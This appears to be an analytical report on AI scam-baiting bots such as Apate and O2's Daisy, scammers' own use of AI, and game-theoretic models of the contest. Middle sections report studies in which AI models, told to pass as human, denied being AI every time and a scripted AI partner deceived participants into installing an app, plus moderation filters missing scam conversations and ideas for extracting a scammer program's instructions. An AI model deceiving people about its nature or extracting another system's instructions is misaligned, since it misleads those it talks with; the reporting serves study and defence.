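Kaafar, a professor at Macquarie University in Sydney, traces Apate to a scam call he received at a family picnic. He pretended to believe the caller and kept the conversation going for 44 minutes to amuse his children. He then realised that the scammer had spent that time on someone who would never pay. The call had also taken up Kaafar's own time, as 张 points out in *假扮受害者”“以骗制骗”！把“反诈”做成一门生意，这家“奇葩”公司把骗子整不会了*, and that was the reason to use software.

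Kaafar's group at Macquarie built the first version, with about 100 bots. Taylor (2024) reports in *AI chatbots outsmart scammers* that the researchers gave each bot a name. Kaafar also co-wrote *Bot Wars Evolved*, the study in which language models played both scammer and victim.

In August 2024 Macquarie University (2024) announced a pilot with federal funding, in which the university and Apate would share intelligence with CommBank. The bank announced a wider deployment in June 2025. It uses the intelligence to identify new scams, improve its detection systems, and produce alerts and blocks in near real time. The bank doesn't disclose how it uses a detail from a bot to block a payment, so outsiders can't measure how long this takes and whether the mule account is still in use by then.

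Apate sells to institutions and has no consumer app. Its clients include banks, phone companies, government agencies and utilities, according to Сизов's *Апате відправляє агентів ШІ під прикриттям, щоб їх шахраї могли обдурити* (2026). Stockhead's *Sydney start-up’s AI bots turn tables on phone scammers* (2025) reported that T-Mobile, the European operator, was also introducing the system.

Apate has about 20 employees and raised $8.15 million in August 2026, according to 杨 (2026), in *AI初创公司Apate用智能体伪装受害者接触电诈分子以收集情报*. It plans to open an office in London. Mobileum, which sells analytics software to phone companies, became a partner in September 2026 and intends to offer the bots to operators in more countries. The partnership is too new to have produced results.

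#### Why the number of personas means little

In the same week of October 2026, Сизов put the number of Apate's bots in the thousands and Ziniu News put it at more than 350,000. Both could be right, depending on what counts as a bot.

A victim persona is mostly a description and a choice of voice, so software can produce thousands by combining a few lists. For example, 20 ages, two sexes, 25 accents, 20 jobs and 18 temperaments give 360,000 combinations. A persona uses no phone line or computing power until it answers a call, and some may never answer one.

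Variety makes the bots harder to recognise, but the system's capacity, meaning the number of conversations it can hold at once, depends on its computers, its phone lines and how many scammers get in touch.

Apate's own totals, seventeen years of conversation in roughly two and a half years of operation, suggest that on average only about seven bots have been talking at any one time. The number must have been much higher at busy times, and the average has probably risen as the company has grown. The 2.5 million conversations average about seven for each of the 350,000 personas.

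### Seventeen years of scammers' time

Apate gave the totals of 2.5 million conversations and 17 years to TechCrunch, an American technology news site, in October 2026, and Lacsina and others repeated them. Ziniu News notes that no independent auditor has fully checked them. The total time is nevertheless precise enough to compare with the size of the industry it is meant to disrupt:

17 years × 365.25 days × 24 hours ≈ 149,000 hours

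149,000 hours × 60 / 2.5 million conversations ≈ 3.6 minutes per conversation

149,000 hours / 2,000 hours per working year ≈ 75 working years

Calendar years include nights and weekends, so they understate how much of scammers' working time the bots have occupied. One scammer working 2,000 hours a year would need 75 years to work that many hours. Over two and a half years, that is equivalent to keeping about 30 scammers busy full-time.

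The UN human rights office reported in 2023 that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia may have been forced to work in online scams. Thirty workers are about one in 7,000 of that total. The comparison is rough because many people in scam compounds type messages instead of making calls, and many of the people who phone Australians work elsewhere. Compound workers also tend to work far more than 2,000 hours a year, which would make the bots' share even smaller. Still, losing 30 workers would not be a serious loss of labour for the whole industry under any reasonable adjustment.

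The effect on a single call centre could be larger if the bots spent most of their time on calls with a few groups that target Australia. Apate doesn't publish a breakdown that would show this.

The average of 3.6 minutes also combines very different conversations. At 42 seconds each, TPG's 590,000 calls would account for less than ten months of the 17 years, and the other 1.9 million conversations would average about four and a half minutes. Calls to decoy numbers may last longer because the scammers chose those numbers, but texts and emails could also explain the difference. As with Netsafe's Re:scam, outsiders can only estimate how long a scammer spends on a written message, and one scammer can text many people at once.

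The intelligence that conversational AI collects may be worth more than the scammers' time it wastes. Ziniu News reports more than 250,000 useful pieces of information, or one for every ten conversations. These include bank accounts, wallets, phone numbers, website addresses and impersonated brands. A scam website that a bank can block today is much more useful than the name of a bank that scammers often impersonate. A count of distinct mule accounts that banks had not already identified would be far more informative than the overall total.

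### The fall in Commonwealth Bank's scam losses

CommBank's reported scam losses fell by 76%, but most of the fall came before the bots were in use. Some reports on Apate credit it with this much larger success, including one by 杨, which links the fall to CommBank's use of the company's intelligence.

The number comes from an August 2025 announcement by CommBank (2025), which compares the second half of the bank's 2025 financial year (January to June 2025) with the first half of its 2023 financial year (July to December 2022), when losses peaked. The announcement is about a tool for checking suspicious texts and a new way to approve card payments, and it doesn't mention Apate.

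CommBank's *CBA cuts scam losses for customers* (2024) reports that customers' scam losses halved in the year to June 2024. The bank's *CBA 2025 Half Year Results ASX Announcement* (2025) reports that they had fallen more than 70% from their 2022 peak by the second half of 2024. In the table, 100 represents losses in the peak half-year.

| Period | Losses per half-year | Use of Apate's bots |
|---|---|---|
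| July to December 2022 | 100 | None announced |
| July 2023 to June 2024 | 50 or less on average | None announced |
| July to December 2024 | Less than 30 | Pilot announced in August |
| January to June 2025 | 24 | TPG began diverting calls in April; CommBank announced wider use in June |

The 50 in the second row is derived from the bank's statement. No half-year was worse than the peak, so losses in the year to June 2023 were at most 200 on this scale. Half of that is 100 for the following year, or an average of 50 per half-year. Roughly 50 points of the 76-point fall therefore came before the bank and Apate announced their pilot. Fewer than six points came in the first half of 2025, when the bots were operating on a larger scale.

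The bots could therefore account for anything from none of the fall to about a third of it. The upper limit is unrealistic because it would mean that nothing else the bank did after August 2024 contributed to the fall. In November 2024, CommBank (2024) added warnings to its app for certain first-time payments. By the end of that year it was also sending 18,000 alerts a day about suspicious card transactions, six times as many as a year earlier. It spent more than $900 million in the 2025 financial year to protect against fraud, scams, financial crime and cyber threats.

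Several older measures were also still in use. NameCheck, which warns customers when an account's name and number don't seem to match, stopped scam payments worth an estimated $40 million in the year to June 2024. CommBank has published no estimate of the money saved by the bots. CallerCheck lets customers verify that a caller works for the bank. CommBank's *Collaboration is our best defence against scammers* describes joint projects with phone companies, including one in which Optus used scam texts supplied by the bank to block more than 470,000 attempts to impersonate banks.

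The national figures don't show a clear effect either. Australians lost $2.7 billion to scams in 2023, according to Taylor, and about $2 billion in 2024, according to the Australian Department of Education's *Groundbreaking research tackling real-world problem*. Losses did not keep falling in 2025, when Australians reported losing more than $2.18 billion, according to Bankwest, about 19% less than in 2023. CommBank's customers did much better than the country overall, although the bank's losses and the national total measure different things. SBS's *'New weapon of choice'* (2025) reports that in the first half of 2025 Australians made 24% fewer reports to the national Scamwatch service but lost more money.

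ANZ (2026) reported that customers' scam losses were 24% lower between October 2025 and June 2026 than in the same months a year before. CommBank reported a 20% fall for the first half of 2026, which it attributed partly to its own payment monitoring, according to Capital Brief's *Commonwealth Bank builds new AI agent to combat fraud*. The similar results don't show that the bots have no effect, because Apate works with other Australian banks that it doesn't name, and ANZ could be one of them.

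CommBank could use its own records to estimate how much money the bots have saved. For each blocked payment, it could check whether a bot had reported the receiving account and whether any other source had already done so. The total value of the payments stopped only because of the bots' information would be a reasonable minimum.

Apate's other banking result comes from Ziniu News, which reports that an unnamed Australian bank used outbound bots to disrupt 22 scam operations. This result is harder to interpret because an operation could be a call centre with 100 employees or a single fake website, and "disrupt" could mean anything from arrests to a blocked web address.

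### Daisy

The British operator O2 introduced a bot called Daisy in a press release that Willison dates to 14 November 2024. Daisy plays a chatty grandmother who tells scammers about her family and her knitting. O2 reported that the bot had kept scammers on the phone for up to 40 minutes at a time. It answered calls to decoy numbers, so it did not directly protect O2's customers from the calls they received.

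O2 put the total at "hundreds of hours" but didn't publish the number of calls. Even 900 hours would be less than a fifth of the seven months TPG had reported by December 2025. O2's 40 minutes and TPG's 54 describe their most successful calls, so neither figure measures the length of a typical call.

Daisy was also part of a marketing campaign, launched just before International Fraud Awareness Week. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found it hard to tell whether Daisy was a lasting project or a publicity stunt. It is unclear whether Daisy still takes calls. The campaign may have helped people recognise scams, but that benefit would depend on how many customers saw the advertisements and changed their behaviour, not on how many hours Daisy spent on the phone.

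### The deployments compared

None of the published results comes with a comparison group, such as similar customers whose calls the operator blocked without using a bot.

| Operator | How scammers reach the bot | Main aim | Reported result | Who reported it | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPG | Call diversion | Wasting time, later also intelligence | Nearly 590,000 calls by October 2026 | Apate, through Lacsina | None |
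| TPG, pilot | Call diversion | Wasting time and intelligence | $7.6 million in losses prevented (estimate) | GSMA | None |
| Commonwealth Bank | Decoy numbers and calls diverted by phone companies | Intelligence | 76% fall in scam losses, from all measures | CommBank | None |
| Unnamed Australian bank | The bot makes contact | Intelligence | 22 scam operations disrupted | Ziniu News | None |
| Apate, all clients | All of these routes | Wasting time and intelligence | 2.5 million conversations, 17 years | Apate, through Lacsina | None |
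| O2 (Daisy) | Decoy numbers | Wasting time and publicity | Calls of up to 40 minutes | O2 | None |

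## How fraudsters use AI and screen out bots

Counting the hours that bots take from scammers makes sense only if people are spending those hours. Scammers now use AI too, but mostly to translate messages and draft replies for a person to send, so wasting that person's time is still worthwhile. In a few operations, however, a program handles part or all of the conversation.

### What insiders reported

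For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level scammers who had survived trafficking, but 30 were more senior, including team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

In romance-baiting scams, low-level workers reportedly message strangers in bulk, drop the unpromising ones and spend weeks befriending the rest. Once a victim trusts the worker, a senior specialist takes over to get the money.

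In one scam division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% did the messaging and befriending, which is scripted text conversation that a language model could plausibly handle. The paper's summary applies this figure to scam labour in general, though it comes from that division alone. The figure is also the share of staff whose jobs AI might take over, and isn't evidence that AI has taken over any of them.

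From late 2024 the researchers asked about AI in 34 of the interviews, and all 34 insiders reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to polish drafts, translate messages, or suggest replies based on a victim's chat history. At least three-quarters of these insiders also described routine use of faked media, such as software that swaps the worker's face during a short video call. Trials of automation were much rarer. Some used AI to vary the opening messages or to help one worker chat with several victims at once.

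No insider described a program that did all the befriending or ran a whole scam. The insiders said trafficked workers still cost less than access to the models, which is surprising given how little Chatterbox's language model cost to run. Managers may have been thinking of earlier prices, or of the engineers, phone numbers and social media accounts that an automated system also needs.

Gressel and colleagues call full automation of the scams inevitable in one passage, but elsewhere they expect people to keep handling the final stage, where one mistake can waste weeks of work. The second prediction fits their interviews better.

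### Seven days with an AI partner

The researchers then tested whether a program could do the befriending. Participants chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The participants believed both partners were people, but one was a program running mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both partners followed an agenda based on scam playbooks and kept the conversation friendly rather than romantic.

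The program solved many of the same problems as Chatterbox. It delayed its replies, split them into short messages, added small typing errors and kept a summary of each day. It also restarted conversations that had gone quiet, which Chatterbox never does.

Twenty-two of the 32 people who started the study finished it. They trusted the AI more than the human on an overall score that averaged several questionnaires (p = 0.007). The difference was clear for emotional trust and for how connected they felt, but not statistically significant for reliability (p = 0.076). Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and one described its company as "almost addictive".

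On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 10 people (46%) and the human persuaded 4 (18%). With so few people, the difference is statistically significant only if all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's (p = 0.03). If one of the four had refused the AI, p would be 0.07.

The two requests also differed in their pretexts and in the app they recommended. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some participants may simply have preferred one app.

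The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their normal work. Real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their targets. The researchers therefore expect real scammers to do better, which weakens the case that AI would outperform them. Participants had also agreed to keep chatting every day, whereas a real target can ignore a stranger's message.

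The 46% is not an estimate of how many people would send money, because the app was free and people in a university study have good reason to think it is safe. The request does resemble one step of a real scam, since Chatterbox's romance-baiting scammer also pressed the persona to install an app.

When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since people reinterpret oddities once they know the truth. Participants may also have noticed the oddities earlier and accepted an excuse. One asked the AI whether it was using AI to answer, and believed its story about typing between work projects. A well-timed warning might therefore help some victims, although most would have no human partner to compare with the AI.

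### Safeguards that missed the scam

AI companies can interfere with scams by making their models admit to being AI, or by checking conversations for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested both safeguards. They told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pass as human, then asked whether they were AI. None admitted it in 300 attempts. This also helps baiting bots such as Chatterbox, which would be exposed if their models always admitted to being AI.

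The researchers then generated 250 romance-baiting conversations, each covering seven days, and ran them through three moderation filters. They made similar sets for two other scams and for ordinary chats. The table shows the share of conversations that each filter flagged.

| Filter | Romance baiting | Fake tax demands | Online shopping scams | Ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 | 2.0% | 97.6% | 75.6% | 0.4% |
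| OpenAI's Moderation API | 18.8% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Google's Perspective API | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper reports that the filters detected none of the romance-baiting conversations, because every flag they raised was for the wrong reason. One filter, for example, classified an affectionate joke about awkwardness as harassment.

OpenAI's and Google's filters look mainly for abusive language, so they missed all three scams. Llama Guard did well when the scammer made threats or asked for money. The romance-baiting conversations stopped before the scammer asked for money, and the filters judged each message separately, so they had little to detect. A detector that scores the whole conversation might do better, but the researchers did not test one.

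### From drafting messages to running the call

Most documented operations still use AI as an assistant. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) describes a network that probably worked in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. Its members used ChatGPT to invent dating profiles and investment experts, write and translate messages, and create pictures of forged passports and legal notices. They also used it for office work, including keeping records of workers' debts and fines. The network may have contacted hundreds of targets, and its members mentioned victims who lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses.

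OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes two more networks. One posed as law firms that recover stolen money and as the FBI's complaint centre. It used ChatGPT most often for translation.

The other network, which OpenAI named "Date Bait", automated more of the work. It advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men with expensive tastes. Anyone who clicked reached a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked what kind of relationship they wanted and sent them to Telegram. There, automated messages and people using ChatGPT continued the conversation. A "mentor" then pressed the victim to pay for a series of tasks. OpenAI considers this mixture of automation and human operators unusual. The scammers' own messages suggest that they handled hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI again could not confirm.

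OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the groups the company banned were mostly adding AI to their existing methods. However, OpenAI sees only the scammers who use its models and get caught, so a gang that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers would not appear in these reports.

#### Automated phone calls

The clearest example of a fully automated voice scam is CallFlow, which phones bank customers and conducts the entire conversation. It belongs to Balonx, a Mexican service that rents out fake bank websites by the week. The cybersecurity company Group-IB investigated Balonx, whose developers had left their code, including CallFlow's, exposed online. Speech recognition transcribes the customer's words, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini writes a reply, and a synthetic voice called Carolina reads it out. CallFlow can make 30 calls at once by default, and a manager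 can secretly listen in.

The control panel showed campaigns against several banks, so CallFlow seems to have moved beyond the design stage. But Group-IB does not say how many calls fraudsters made or how many people they defrauded through it. The company's figure of more than 1,100 victims refers to the fake websites. Group-IB also says that most victims could not tell the voice from a person's, but it reports no test of this.

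*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment in which 4,100 people in the United States heard recordings or read transcripts of scams. The caller's persuasiveness was the best predictor of compliance, whether or not the participant thought the caller was an AI. Participants who often used AI were no better at recognising its voice. A warning that a voice is synthetic may therefore protect people less than a warning that the request is typical of a scam. However, people may react differently to a live call than to a recording.

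#### The FBI's count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints with AI-related information, about 2% of all complaints. Losses in these complaints came to $893 million, about 4% of all losses.

| Type of complaint | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
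| Technical and customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

These figures probably miss most of the AI that scammers use, because victims rarely see it. Only 2.7% of confidence and romance complaints mention AI, yet all 34 insiders from scam compounds described using ChatGPT every day. The FBI believes many victims of investment scams don't realise how much AI was involved.

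Some complaints may count for other reasons. A fake investment that advertises an "AI trading system" could qualify even if people wrote every message. The breakdown by type is also incomplete, since its categories cover only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints.

The count can't show whether AI translated a message, cloned a relative's voice or ran the whole conversation. It also doesn't show a trend, because the report gives no comparable figures for earlier years.

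### How scammers test their contacts

Scammers screen their contacts mainly to find people worth the effort. Workers told Gressel and colleagues that in the first few conversations they had to learn a target's age, job, family situation, daily schedule and investment experience. The workers' team then decided whether to continue. They dropped people who had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts. A baiting bot can fail this screening because its persona seems poor or distant, even if no one suspects it is a program.

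Scammers also check whether the contact is real, as they did in most of Chatterbox's conversations. Some asked directly, often remarking on how many fake people there are online. Others asked for a selfie, often after moving to WhatsApp, when they had already put some work into the relationship.

Asking whether someone is a bot is a weak test, because a bot can give the same answer as a person. A selfie used to be stronger evidence, but Chatterbox can send fake ones. Victims also check whether scammers are who they claim to be, and scam compounds use face-swapping software to satisfy those who ask for a video call.

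Some Nigerian scammers use a code word early in the conversation to recognise one another and avoid wasting time. The bot Chatterbox replied that it didn't know the word and asked what it meant. This reply, which Spokoyny and colleagues call gullible, was a good one because a real victim would probably have said the same. If the bot had recognised the word, the scammer might have left at once.

Payment is harder to fake. The Poipet network asked victims for screenshots of their transfers, and some scammers stopped engaging with ScamChatBot because it had none to send. By the time scammers ask for a screenshot, however, they have usually disclosed a payment account.

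It is difficult to measure how often these tests expose a bot, because a scammer who leaves without explanation may have recognised one, lost interest or found a better target. Spokoyny and colleagues conclude from the questions that scammers know about traps and consider whether it is worth continuing. Genuine dating app users ask strangers similar questions, so the tests alone don't show that scammers are looking for AI.

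### When the scammer is also a program

Scammers lose little when a bot keeps a program on the line instead of a person. A bot talking to CallFlow occupies one of the program's 30 default connections, but it doesn't take up an employee's time. The hours that phone companies report would be the same whether the caller was a person or a program, so they could keep rising even as scammers lost less.

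Baiting may even take up more of the defenders' time than the scammers'. If Chatterbox talked to a program, its human reviewers would be working to keep a machine busy.

A program can also talk to every contact and pass only the promising ones to a person. Date Bait's receptionist already does part of this by collecting each target's preferences before anyone on Telegram gets involved. A baiting bot would have to get past the receptionist before it could waste a person's time. Automated screening could also apply the same tests to everyone, whereas a tired worker may skip some.

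Scammers' use of AI programs also creates an opportunity for baiting bots. A language model reacts to whatever text it receives, so a bot might persuade a scammer's program to name an account early, offer several accounts or reveal its instructions. The program may also keep answering odd questions that could make a person hang up, unless its designer has told it when to stop.

None of the studies tested this on a real scammer's program. In the simulations by Basta and colleagues, the victim model mainly tried to prolong the conversation rather than obtain payment details. Its occasional slips suggest that a scammer's program could also give itself away. Baiting bots have the same weakness, and a scammer's program could try to extract their instructions in return.

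A program can disclose only what its operator has given it. If people still handle the final stage of the scam, as Gressel and colleagues expect, the program that befriends victims may never have an account number. Manipulating it might reveal a link or a username, but the defender's bot would still need to convince a human scammer to get the payment details.

### Whether scammers have adapted to bots or borrowed from them

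The best evidence that scammers adapt to bots still comes from scambaiters, who have found that scammers soon recognise Lenny. There is much less evidence for newer bots, because none of the studies compares scammers' behaviour before and after a phone company introduced one.

TPG's figures give no sign that scammers were learning to recognise its bots, which should have made the calls shorter. The average call lasted about 31 seconds during the pilot and, judging by the growth in the totals, about a minute for calls diverted between the pilot and December 2025. This doesn't prove that scammers failed to adapt, because TPG may have improved the bots or changed which calls it diverted.

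Criminals use the same technology as baiting bots. CallFlow works like a voice bot that poses as a victim, and it also uses an invented name and job. Nothing in Group-IB's investigation suggests that CallFlow's developers copied a baiting bot. They had no need to, because companies sell all the main parts as ordinary services.

A complete persona system could still save criminals a lot of work, because both Chatterbox and the AI partner needed special software to handle delays, long gaps and weeks of shared history. Gressel and colleagues have withheld their program's code, its prompts and the scam playbook, although verified researchers can ask for the code. They published the synthetic conversations, which developers can use to train better detectors. A scammer could also use them to train a more convincing program, but the compounds already have thousands of real conversations to learn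 from.

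## A model of the contest between bots and scammers

A baiting bot hurts a scammer financially only if the conversation costs the scammer something. Before either side had language models, Herley (2012) worked out in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* how that cost affects which victims a scammer chooses.

### Why scammers want gullible replies

Herley, a Microsoft researcher, looked at emails that promise the reader a share of a fortune. In one online collection, 51% of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named other West African countries, although the story had long been a joke. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but the scammer has to deal individually with everyone who replies, and loses money on anyone who later sees through the scam. Herley argues that an absurd story helps the scammer because sceptical people ignore it, so those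 who reply are more likely to pay.

Suppose a scammer can send either a far-fetched email or a plausible one, and every victim pays $2,000. The numbers are invented.

| | Far-fetched email | Plausible email |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 250 | 5,000 |
| People who pay | 5 | 10 |
| Profit if each conversation costs $5 | $8,750 | −$5,000 |
| Profit if each conversation costs $0.10 | $9,975 | $19,500 |

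If each conversation costs $5, sending the plausible email gets the scammer twice as many victims but loses money, because the scammer also has to talk to 4,990 people who never pay.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley has no data on which emails earn more. New scammers may just copy a low-effort format that used to work, and a few subtler emails may make most of the money. Herley's arithmetic is still correct, but it may not explain why scammers mention Nigeria.

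AI changes the calculation, as the last row shows. *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2023) argues that the work of persuading people limited human-run scams far more than the number of replies did. A scammer with a cheap language model can afford to pursue sceptical people too.

A far-fetched email also doesn't deter the operators of baiting bots, because they want to reply. If 250 bots answered each email, they would send half the replies to the far-fetched one but under 5% of the replies to the plausible one.

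### How many bots would remove the profit

Let r be the bot share, meaning the fraction of a scammer's conversations that are with bots. If a real person pays with probability q, a payment brings in G, and every conversation costs C, the average profit per conversation is

profit = (1 − r) · q · G − C

The profit disappears when r = 1 − C / (qG). For the far-fetched email, q is 2%, G is $2,000 and C is $5, so bots have to make up 87.5% of the conversations, or seven bots for every real person. If AI cuts C to $0.10, the break-even share rises to 99.75%, or 399 bots for every real person.

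Basta and colleagues estimate that each bot conversation costs the defender $0.10 to $0.30 in language-model fees. The 1,750 bots needed to wipe out the far-fetched email's $8,750 profit would therefore cost $175 to $525. If the scammer pays only $0.10 a conversation, wiping out the $9,975 profit would take 99,750 bots and cost the defender about $10,000 to $30,000. Flooding scammers with bots is good value only if each conversation costs the defender much less than it costs the scammer. Even then, the five victims lose $10,000 unless the scammer gives up or runs out of time to reach them.

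Bots can drive out a small scammer well before the average profit reaches zero. A scammer with $500 can afford 100 conversations at $5 each. The chance that nobody pays is 13% without bots and 37% if half the contacts are bots. Herley gives a harsher example, in which a scammer starts with $10,000, spends $20 on each target and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. That scammer has a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim.

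The bot share can also be much higher for one scammer than for the whole industry. The scambaiter Kitboga had several bots phone the same small call centre at once and kept its entire staff busy, according to Frank on Fraud's *AI Bot Army*. Lacsina reported 2.5 million conversations for Apate's bots, but the bot share can't be calculated from that figure because there is no matching count of the real people those scammers reached.

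#### Adding false victims

Herley suggested adding false victims, and expected a larger effect than the break-even formula implies. In Herley's model, the scammer ranks contacts by how promising they look and pursues only those above a cut-off. When real victims become rarer, the scammer has to raise the cut-off and so misses more of them. In one example, when victims become ten times rarer, the share of the population that the scammer defrauds falls by a factor of 45, or by a factor of 3,500 if victims are already very rare.

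These factors overstate what bots would achieve, because the examples remove real victims instead of adding false ones. Adding enough bots to make victims ten times rarer would leave the number of real victims unchanged, so the number defrauded would fall by a factor of 4.5 or 350. But Herley's calculation also assumes that the extra contacts look like ordinary poor prospects, and bots that look like good prospects would do more damage to scammers.

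### A scammer who has to guess

The break-even formula treats every conversation alike, but real scammers drop contacts who seem suspicious. Satyam and colleagues include this behaviour in a game, a mathematical model in which each side chooses its best response to the other. The scammer is talking to either a real victim or a bot and doesn't know which.

The scammer starts with a belief p, which is the estimated probability that the contact is real. Each turn of the conversation then gives a green, yellow or red signal. Victims give green signals 70% of the time, yellow 25% and red 5%. Bots give green 20% of the time, yellow 50% and red 30%. The scammer updates the belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence:

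new p = P(signal | victim) · p / [P(signal | victim) · p + P(signal | bot) · (1 − p)]

Suppose 30% of contacts are bots, so p starts at 0.70, and the first three signals are green, yellow and red.

| Signal | Calculation | New belief | Chance of moving to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.700 | 82% |
| Green | 0.70 × 0.700 / (0.70 × 0.700 + 0.20 × 0.300) | 0.891 | 92% |
| Yellow | 0.25 × 0.891 / (0.25 × 0.891 + 0.50 × 0.109) | 0.803 | 88% |
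| Red | 0.05 × 0.803 / (0.05 × 0.803 + 0.30 × 0.197) | 0.405 | 51% |

The last column applies to a scammer who is still building trust before telling the false story. The chance of moving on is 1 / (1 + e^(−5(p − 0.40))), so a suspicious scammer advances more slowly. The simulations round each belief to one of ten levels, which changes the numbers slightly.

Satyam and colleagues describe the signals as only weakly informative, but one red signal halved the belief in this example. Over three turns, a bot has about a two-in-three chance of giving at least one red signal, compared with about one in seven for a real victim.

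Both sides try to score as many points as possible:

| Event | Defender's points | Scammer's points |
|---|---|---|
| Each turn with a bot | +3 | −5 |
| Each turn with a real victim | 0 | 0 |
| The bot obtains a payment account | +150 | 0 |
| A real victim pays | 0 | +100 |
| The scammer abandons the conversation | 0 | −20 |

The researchers repeatedly adjusted each side's strategy towards its best response until neither side could gain by changing strategy. They then simulated 2,000 conversations for each setting. With a bot share of 30%, the scammer gained an average of 52.9 points from a real victim and lost 32.3 to a bot. Bots obtained an account in 22.9% of their conversations.

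Most of the values in the model are assumptions. The researchers tuned the cost per turn and the penalty for abandoning a conversation to resemble the email deployment that Siadati and colleagues studied. They chose the signal probabilities to make the game neither trivial nor random, rather than from measurements.

### Deterring scammers or learning from them

Satyam and colleagues varied the bot share from 5% to 80%. The scammer's average payoff turned negative between 55% and 60%, but the bots collected the most accounts at about 45%.

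| Bot share | Bot conversations that disclosed an account | Accounts disclosed per 1,000 contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39.4% | 20 |
| 10% | 39% | 39 |
| 30% | 22.9% | 69 |
| 45% | 18% | 81 |
| 80% | 3.5% | 28 |

At first, adding bots increases the number of accounts obtained. But it also makes scammers more suspicious, and eventually they leave so early that adding bots reduces that number. Scammers abandoned fewer than 1% of conversations at a bot share of 5%, and 77.6% at 80%. An operator who mainly wants account details should therefore stop adding bots sooner than one who wants to make scams unprofitable.

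The bots did little to protect the real people scammers reached. About half of those people paid, and that share fell only when bots were very common. Total payments fell mainly because scammers spent more of a fixed number of conversations on bots. Assuming a fixed number is reasonable for a call centre, but scammers who have automated the early conversation could start more conversations and reach as many real people as before.

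The scammers in the model also know the exact bot share, while real scammers have to guess. If a publicity campaign made them overestimate it, they might hang up sooner on everyone, so a few bots could deter them as much as many bots do in the model. The same campaign would make it harder to obtain accounts. An operator who wants intelligence benefits from secrecy, because scammers who underestimate the share stay longer and disclose more.

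### Asking for the account without losing the scammer

A bot can probe by asking directly for account details, or it can wait for the scammer to offer them. In the model, probing raises the probability of a red signal from 30% to 52%. But when a scammer at the disclosure stage commits to taking a payment, a probing bot gets the details 85% of the time, compared with 30% for a bot that doesn't probe.

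Bots that could probe got accounts in 22.9% of conversations, compared with 9.9% for cautious bots that never probed. That advantage nearly disappeared when scammers became modestly better at detecting bots. At a detection skill of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the rates were 9.7% and 9.4%. At 1, they were 3.9% and 3.4%.

The model assumes that probing helps, so the simulations can't show how much it would help in practice. The original advantage also varies between simulations, as another comparison in the paper, with the same ordinary scammer, gives 20.6% and 14.2%. The 30% figure for cautious bots also seems low. A scammer who wants a bank transfer has to give an account number to anyone who agrees to pay, and real bots obtained many accounts by asking how to pay and then claiming that the payment had failed. In the model, asking for payment instructions counts as compliant behaviour, which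 makes a bot look more like a victim.

The scammer's patience made a bigger difference than the bot's approach. Probing bots obtained accounts from 33.1% of scammers who tolerated suspicious signals, but 9.9% of those who left quickly. For cautious bots, the rates were 22.2% and 5.8%. An operator with limited staff might therefore do better by focusing on patient scammers than by making every bot ask more aggressively.

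### Whether better bots beat better screening

Satyam and colleagues conclude that the arms race favours defenders when bots and scammers improve at the same pace. They measure improvements in the bots' mimicry and the scammers' detection on scales from 0 to 1. Better mimicry makes a bot's signals more like a victim's, so at 0.5 the bot gives red signals 17.5% of the time instead of 30%. Better detection moves victims' signals towards green and bots' signals towards red.

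Raising mimicry alone to 0.75 increased the disclosure rate from 22.9% to 51.8%, while raising detection alone to 1 reduced it to 2.4%. The disagreement is about what happens when both improve.

In all the improved cases that the researchers call "equal pace", mimicry is higher than detection. The table compares these cases with what would happen if mimicry only matched detection. The ranges in the last column follow from nearby results in the paper's text and tables, assuming that better mimicry never lowers the disclosure rate and better detection never raises it.

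| Detection | Mimicry in the "equal pace" case | Disclosure rate in that case | Disclosure rate if mimicry equalled detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 23.3% | 11.3% to 23.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 30.0% | 11.3% to 23.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 36.7% | 11.7% to 30.0% |
| 0.75 | None | None | 8.7% to 36.7% |

If both sides improved to 0.25, the defender would gain almost nothing at best and could lose half the disclosures. At 0.5 and 0.75, the ranges allow either side to gain. The "equal pace" cases therefore don't support the claim that defenders win when both sides improve equally.

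Even equal numbers on the two scales wouldn't mean equal effort. Raising mimicry by 0.25 might take a week of work on prompts, while raising detection by 0.25 might take a year of collecting data, or the reverse. The model also favours the defender by assuming that a bot with perfect mimicry gives exactly the same signals as a victim, so no amount of detection skill can expose it.

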